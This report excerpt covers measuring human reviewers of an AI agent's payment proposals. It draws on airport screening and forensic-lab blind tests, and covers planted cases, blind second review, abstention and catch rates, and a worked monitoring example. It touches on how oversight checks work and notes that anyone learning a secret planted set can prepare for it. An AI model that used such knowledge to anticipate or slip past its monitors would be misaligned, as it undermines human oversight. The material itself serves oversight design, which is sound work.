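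Planted images can also show how attention changes during a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which the catch rate under high workload began to fall after ten minutes, slowly at first and then faster.

The airport's data did not include a usable false-alarm rate, because many of the bags that the software counted as stopped without a planted image contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been taken out. Without one, a screener could improve her score by pressing the button more often. A company could guard against this by also planting legitimate cases that look odd, such as an invoice from a genuine supplier that has just changed banks.

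Planting cases also changes the work being measured. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and airports plant images partly to counter the low-prevalence effect. The measured catch rate is therefore that of people who expect to find something. If a company planted cases only in January, the results would be weak evidence of how alert its clerks were in July. Screeners may also relax too soon and assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no planted image. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to continue covert tests.

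Planted cases also inflate the abstention rate unless the company leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose clerks hold back 50 of 1,000 real payments. If the company adds 30 planted ones and the clerks hold back 21 of them, the rate rises from 5.0 to 6.9 per cent, even though the clerks treated the real payments the same way.

### Hidden tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, whose firearms examiners sometimes recognised test items, also hides tests in most of its other work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff make these tests. They buy blood with a known alcohol content, leave their own fingerprints on tools and invent suspects with names and addresses. Police officers let the laboratory submit requests in their names, and the staff tell the officer about each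 test so that a phone call from an analyst won't expose it. A company that planted a false invoice would similarly have to warn the supplier, in case a clerk rang to check it.

By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 hidden tests and reported recognising 51 of them, or about 6 per cent. The share was 11 per cent in drug analysis. Some forms were suspiciously neat, so the quality staff began filling them in with their other hand. One analyst noticed that the fingerprints on a crowbar were where nobody using it would have held it. Others may have had suspicions they did not report, even though the laboratory offered gift cards for reporting them. The laboratory's director, Peter Stout, told Undark that staff were still working out how to make bullets look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall.

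The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory, but that does not mean all were correct, because it accepts an answer of "inconclusive" if the evidence is poor enough to justify it. *Blind testing in firearms* covers 558 comparisons with known answers, made between 2015 and 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40 per cent of the comparisons, including 74 per cent of those involving different guns. The laboratory chose difficult comparisons on purpose, so the 40 per cent does not show how often examiners abstain in ordinary cases. A company should give the same kind of breakdown for its planted cases, reporting how many its clerks rejected, held back and approved instead of a single pass rate.

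Hidden tests can also locate a fault outside the reviewer. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021) reports on 376 fingerprints that a laboratory planted in 144 cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they found no match for 41 per cent of the prints although the right person was in the database. For the prints that examiners searched, the software placed the right person among its top ten candidates only 41.7 per cent of the time. Examiners overlooked the right person in the software's results only twice, so telling them to be more careful would have achieved little. Similarly, clerks may miss a changed bank account because the review screen doesn't show the old one.

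The main cost is labour. Hundl and colleagues estimate that the programme needs at least two full-time staff. In 2018, prepared blood and other toxicology supplies cost about $29,000, while no other section's supplies cost more than $600. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that Houston ran the programme without a substantial budget increase, but warns that smaller laboratories with no quality division would find it hard to copy.

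The programme is still running. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), the laboratory submitted 156 hidden tests in toxicology in 2025, 72 in drug analysis and 12 in firearms. The firearms tests are too few to reveal much about rare errors. Even if examiners handled all twelve correctly, the true failure rate on such cases could be as high as 22 per cent.

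### Checking a sample again

Planted cases do not show how common real bad cases are. For that, a company can draw a random sample of finished cases and have someone else review them. The sample must include approved cases, since those contain the errors that clerks missed. Suppose clerks review 20,000 payments in a quarter:

| | Payments | Checked again | Found to be bad | Estimated bad in total |
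|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 19,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 114 |
| Held back or rejected | 1,000 | 200 | 56 | 280 |

The company can estimate that 394 of the 20,000 payments were bad, a base rate of 2.0 per cent. The clerks stopped or held back 280 of the 394, a catch rate of 71 per cent. They also stopped or held back 720 of the 19,606 good payments, a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent.

These estimates depend heavily on the six bad payments among the approved ones. Finding six in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2 to 1.3 per cent, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 53 to 87 per cent. If clerks catch 70 of 100 planted cases, the 95 per cent interval is narrower, from about 61 to 79 per cent. Planted cases give a more precise estimate for less work, but only for the kind of case that the company thought to plant, while second reviews cover the errors that really occur.

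A second reviewer who only rereads the file may miss what the first one missed. Rechecking slides in cervical screening had this weakness, and rapid prescreening was meant to avoid it. The second reviewer of a payment should therefore have more time and better evidence than the first, and should call the supplier even if nothing looks wrong.

The second reviewer should also not know what the first reviewer decided. Scientific American described a firearms case in Rhode Island in which one examiner declared a match and later examiners, who knew this, overlooked clear differences between the items. At Houston's laboratory, a second examiner normally sees the first one's conclusions. When the laboratory concealed them in 40 firearms cases, the two examiners disagreed in eight. In its hidden firearms tests, where it normally did not conceal them, it recorded only one such disagreement across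 at least 26 tests between 2018 and mid-2021. The cases differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but if a company lets second reviewers see the first answer, their agreement may be very weak evidence that the answer is right.

The choice of measure also determines how soon a company can notice a problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the abstention rate from 5 to 3 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alert, it needs about 1,500 cases in each period. But a problem may cause a much smaller fall. If 2 per cent of payments are bad and the catch rate drops from 70 to 50 per cent, the abstention rate falls only from 5.0 to 4.6 per cent, assuming that false alarms stay the same. Detecting that fall would take about 45,000 payments in each period, while the company could detect the same drop in the catch rate with about 93 planted cases in each period.

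### Proposed indicators and the evidence for them

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* combines planted faults with several other indicators, but reports no experiment of its own. Some of the indicators have support from elsewhere:

| Indicator | What it should reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted faults, without the machine's help | Competence | Similar scores predicted covert-test results at one airport |
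| The same catch rate over time | Loss of vigilance | It fell during airport shifts and in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands |
| Override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate | Too few or too many overrides | No direct test found |
| Share of judgements recorded before the machine's answer appears, and how often the two disagree | Whether reviewers think for themselves | Deciding first has reduced over-reliance, but no test of the indicator found |
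| Median review time compared with the time available | Rushed reviews | Programmers who caught silent defects took longer, partly because they repaired them |
| Missing information in decision records | Whether reviewers had what they needed | No direct test found |
| Time taken to stop the system in a drill | Whether the power to halt is real | No direct test found |

The paper suggests that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not really reviewing, but that is too strong when errors are rare. If an agent gets 0.2 per cent of payments wrong, a clerk who reviews 500 has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no errors, in which case she would be right to override nothing.

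There is better evidence for having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. The paper cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to do this relied less on the machine. The paper also predicts that reviewers who see the answer first will share more of the machine's errors, but nobody seems to have tested this with reviewers of AI agents. A clerk who must form her own view of every payment does much of the work that the agent was supposed to save, so a company could require this for only a random tenth of payments.

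Another prediction is that when there are many actions to review, auditing a sample catches more errors than asking people to approve every action. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which fits part of the prediction, but the experiment had no group that audited a sample.

The paper also proposes checking whether planted cases are realistic by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by her miss rate on planted ones. A ratio of 1 means the agent's errors are no harder for her to spot than the planted ones. If clerks miss 30 per cent of planted errors but second reviews suggest they miss 60 per cent of the agent's own, the ratio is 2, and the planted cases have made a catch rate of 40 per cent look like 70 per cent. Planting copies of the agent's past mistakes should bring the two miss rates closer together. The paper recommends keeping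 the planted set secret and changing it regularly, since anyone who learns it can prepare for it.

### Two months with the same abstention rate

A monitoring record can put these measures side by side. Suppose six clerks review payments that an AI agent proposes, and standing rules let some payments through without review. Apart from the row for planted cases, the figures cover only real payments:

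| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Payments proposed | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Bypassed review | 1,000 (20%) | 4,000 (50%) |
| Reviewed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| **Abstentions** | **200 (5.0%)** | **200 (5.0%)** |
| *Type:* escalated | 70 | 160 |
| asked for evidence | 110 | 30 |
| declined to decide | 20 | 10 |
| *Reason:* changed bank details | 90 | 25 |
| amount does not match the order | 60 | 20 |
| another stated reason | 30 | 15 |
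| none given | 20 | 140 |
| Abstentions upheld on second review | 62 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Planted cases stopped or held back | 70 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Median time per case | 95 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Bad payments among 400 approved ones checked again | 2 | 5 |

A manager who saw only the abstention rate would find nothing wrong in June. But the clerks' catch rate for planted cases was 29 points lower, a gap much too large to be chance. They spent less than a quarter as long on a typical payment and gave no reason for most of their abstentions. They also telephoned fewer suppliers and passed more payments to the director. The number of bad payments among those approved rose from two to five, which also suggests weaker checking but could easily be luck.

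The steady 5 per cent rate is suspicious. If the standing rules let through mostly routine payments, the payments left for the clerks should have been more doubtful in June than in March, and equally careful clerks would have held back a larger share of them.

The result is worse when payments that bypassed review are counted. Suppose 2 per cent of reviewed payments and 0.5 per cent of the others were bad in both months. March would have had 85 bad payments, and at the planted-case catch rate the clerks would have stopped 56 of them, or 66 per cent. June would have had 100, of which the clerks would have seen 80. At June's catch rate of 41 per cent, they would have stopped about 33, so the share of all bad payments stopped would have halved to about 33 per cent.

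An abstention counts as upheld here if a second reviewer, given the same file and not told the first answer, would also have held the payment. It still counts if the payment later proves genuine, because the first reviewer may have had good reason to telephone the supplier even if the supplier then confirms the account. The company needs written criteria for this judgement. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a firearms proficiency test in which almost half the answers were inconclusive. The examiners' professional association had accepted that such answers can be inappropriate, but its report did not explain how to tell when they are.

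The record describes the team as a whole. The company can't use it to rank clerks, because each clerk saw only about 17 planted cases a month, and an individual catch rate of 70 per cent would be uncertain by about 22 points either way. The record also doesn't show what went wrong. To find out, the company could make the comparisons described earlier, for example by putting some randomly chosen clerks back on an old review screen.

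### When to investigate and when to set a target

The abstention rate is most useful for showing when to investigate. With 4,000 payments a month and a usual rate of 5 per cent, the rate should fall between about 4.3 and 5.7 per cent in 19 months out of 20 if it varies only by chance. A rate outside that range would justify reading some files and talking to the clerks. In practice the range should be wider, because doubtful payments tend to arrive together, for example when a large supplier changes its bank.

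The other measures need limits of their own, since the abstention rate would not have prompted an investigation in June. But if a company watches five independent measures and each gives a false alert one month in 20, it will have at least one false alert in about 23 per cent of months. It could set wider limits, or wait until two measures give alerts before doing more than reading a few files.

The company should not turn the usual 5 per cent into a target. The clerks would have met it exactly in June, and a manager who had promised 5 per cent would have had no reason to look further. Investigators can also find that a change was good. If the rate falls to 3 per cent while the catch rate on planted cases holds steady and second reviewers find fewer bad payments, the agent has probably improved, and the clerks should not have to bring the rate back up to 5 per cent.

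A target makes more sense when a written rule specifies which cases a reviewer must hold back, as with go-arounds from unstable approaches. Suppose clerks must telephone the supplier before approving any payment above €10,000 to a new bank account. If 120 payments met that description last month and the clerks called about 90 of them, they complied 75 per cent of the time. The company can reasonably aim for 100 per cent, because it can identify each of the 30 missed calls as a failure. Clerks could not raise the figure by querying harmless payments, since only payments covered by the rule count. A clerk could still record a call she never made, so the company should check the entries against the telephone records.

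A fraudster who learns of the rule may ask for €9,900, and clerks who follow the rule perfectly could still pay him. Some of the planted cases should therefore fall just below the limit.
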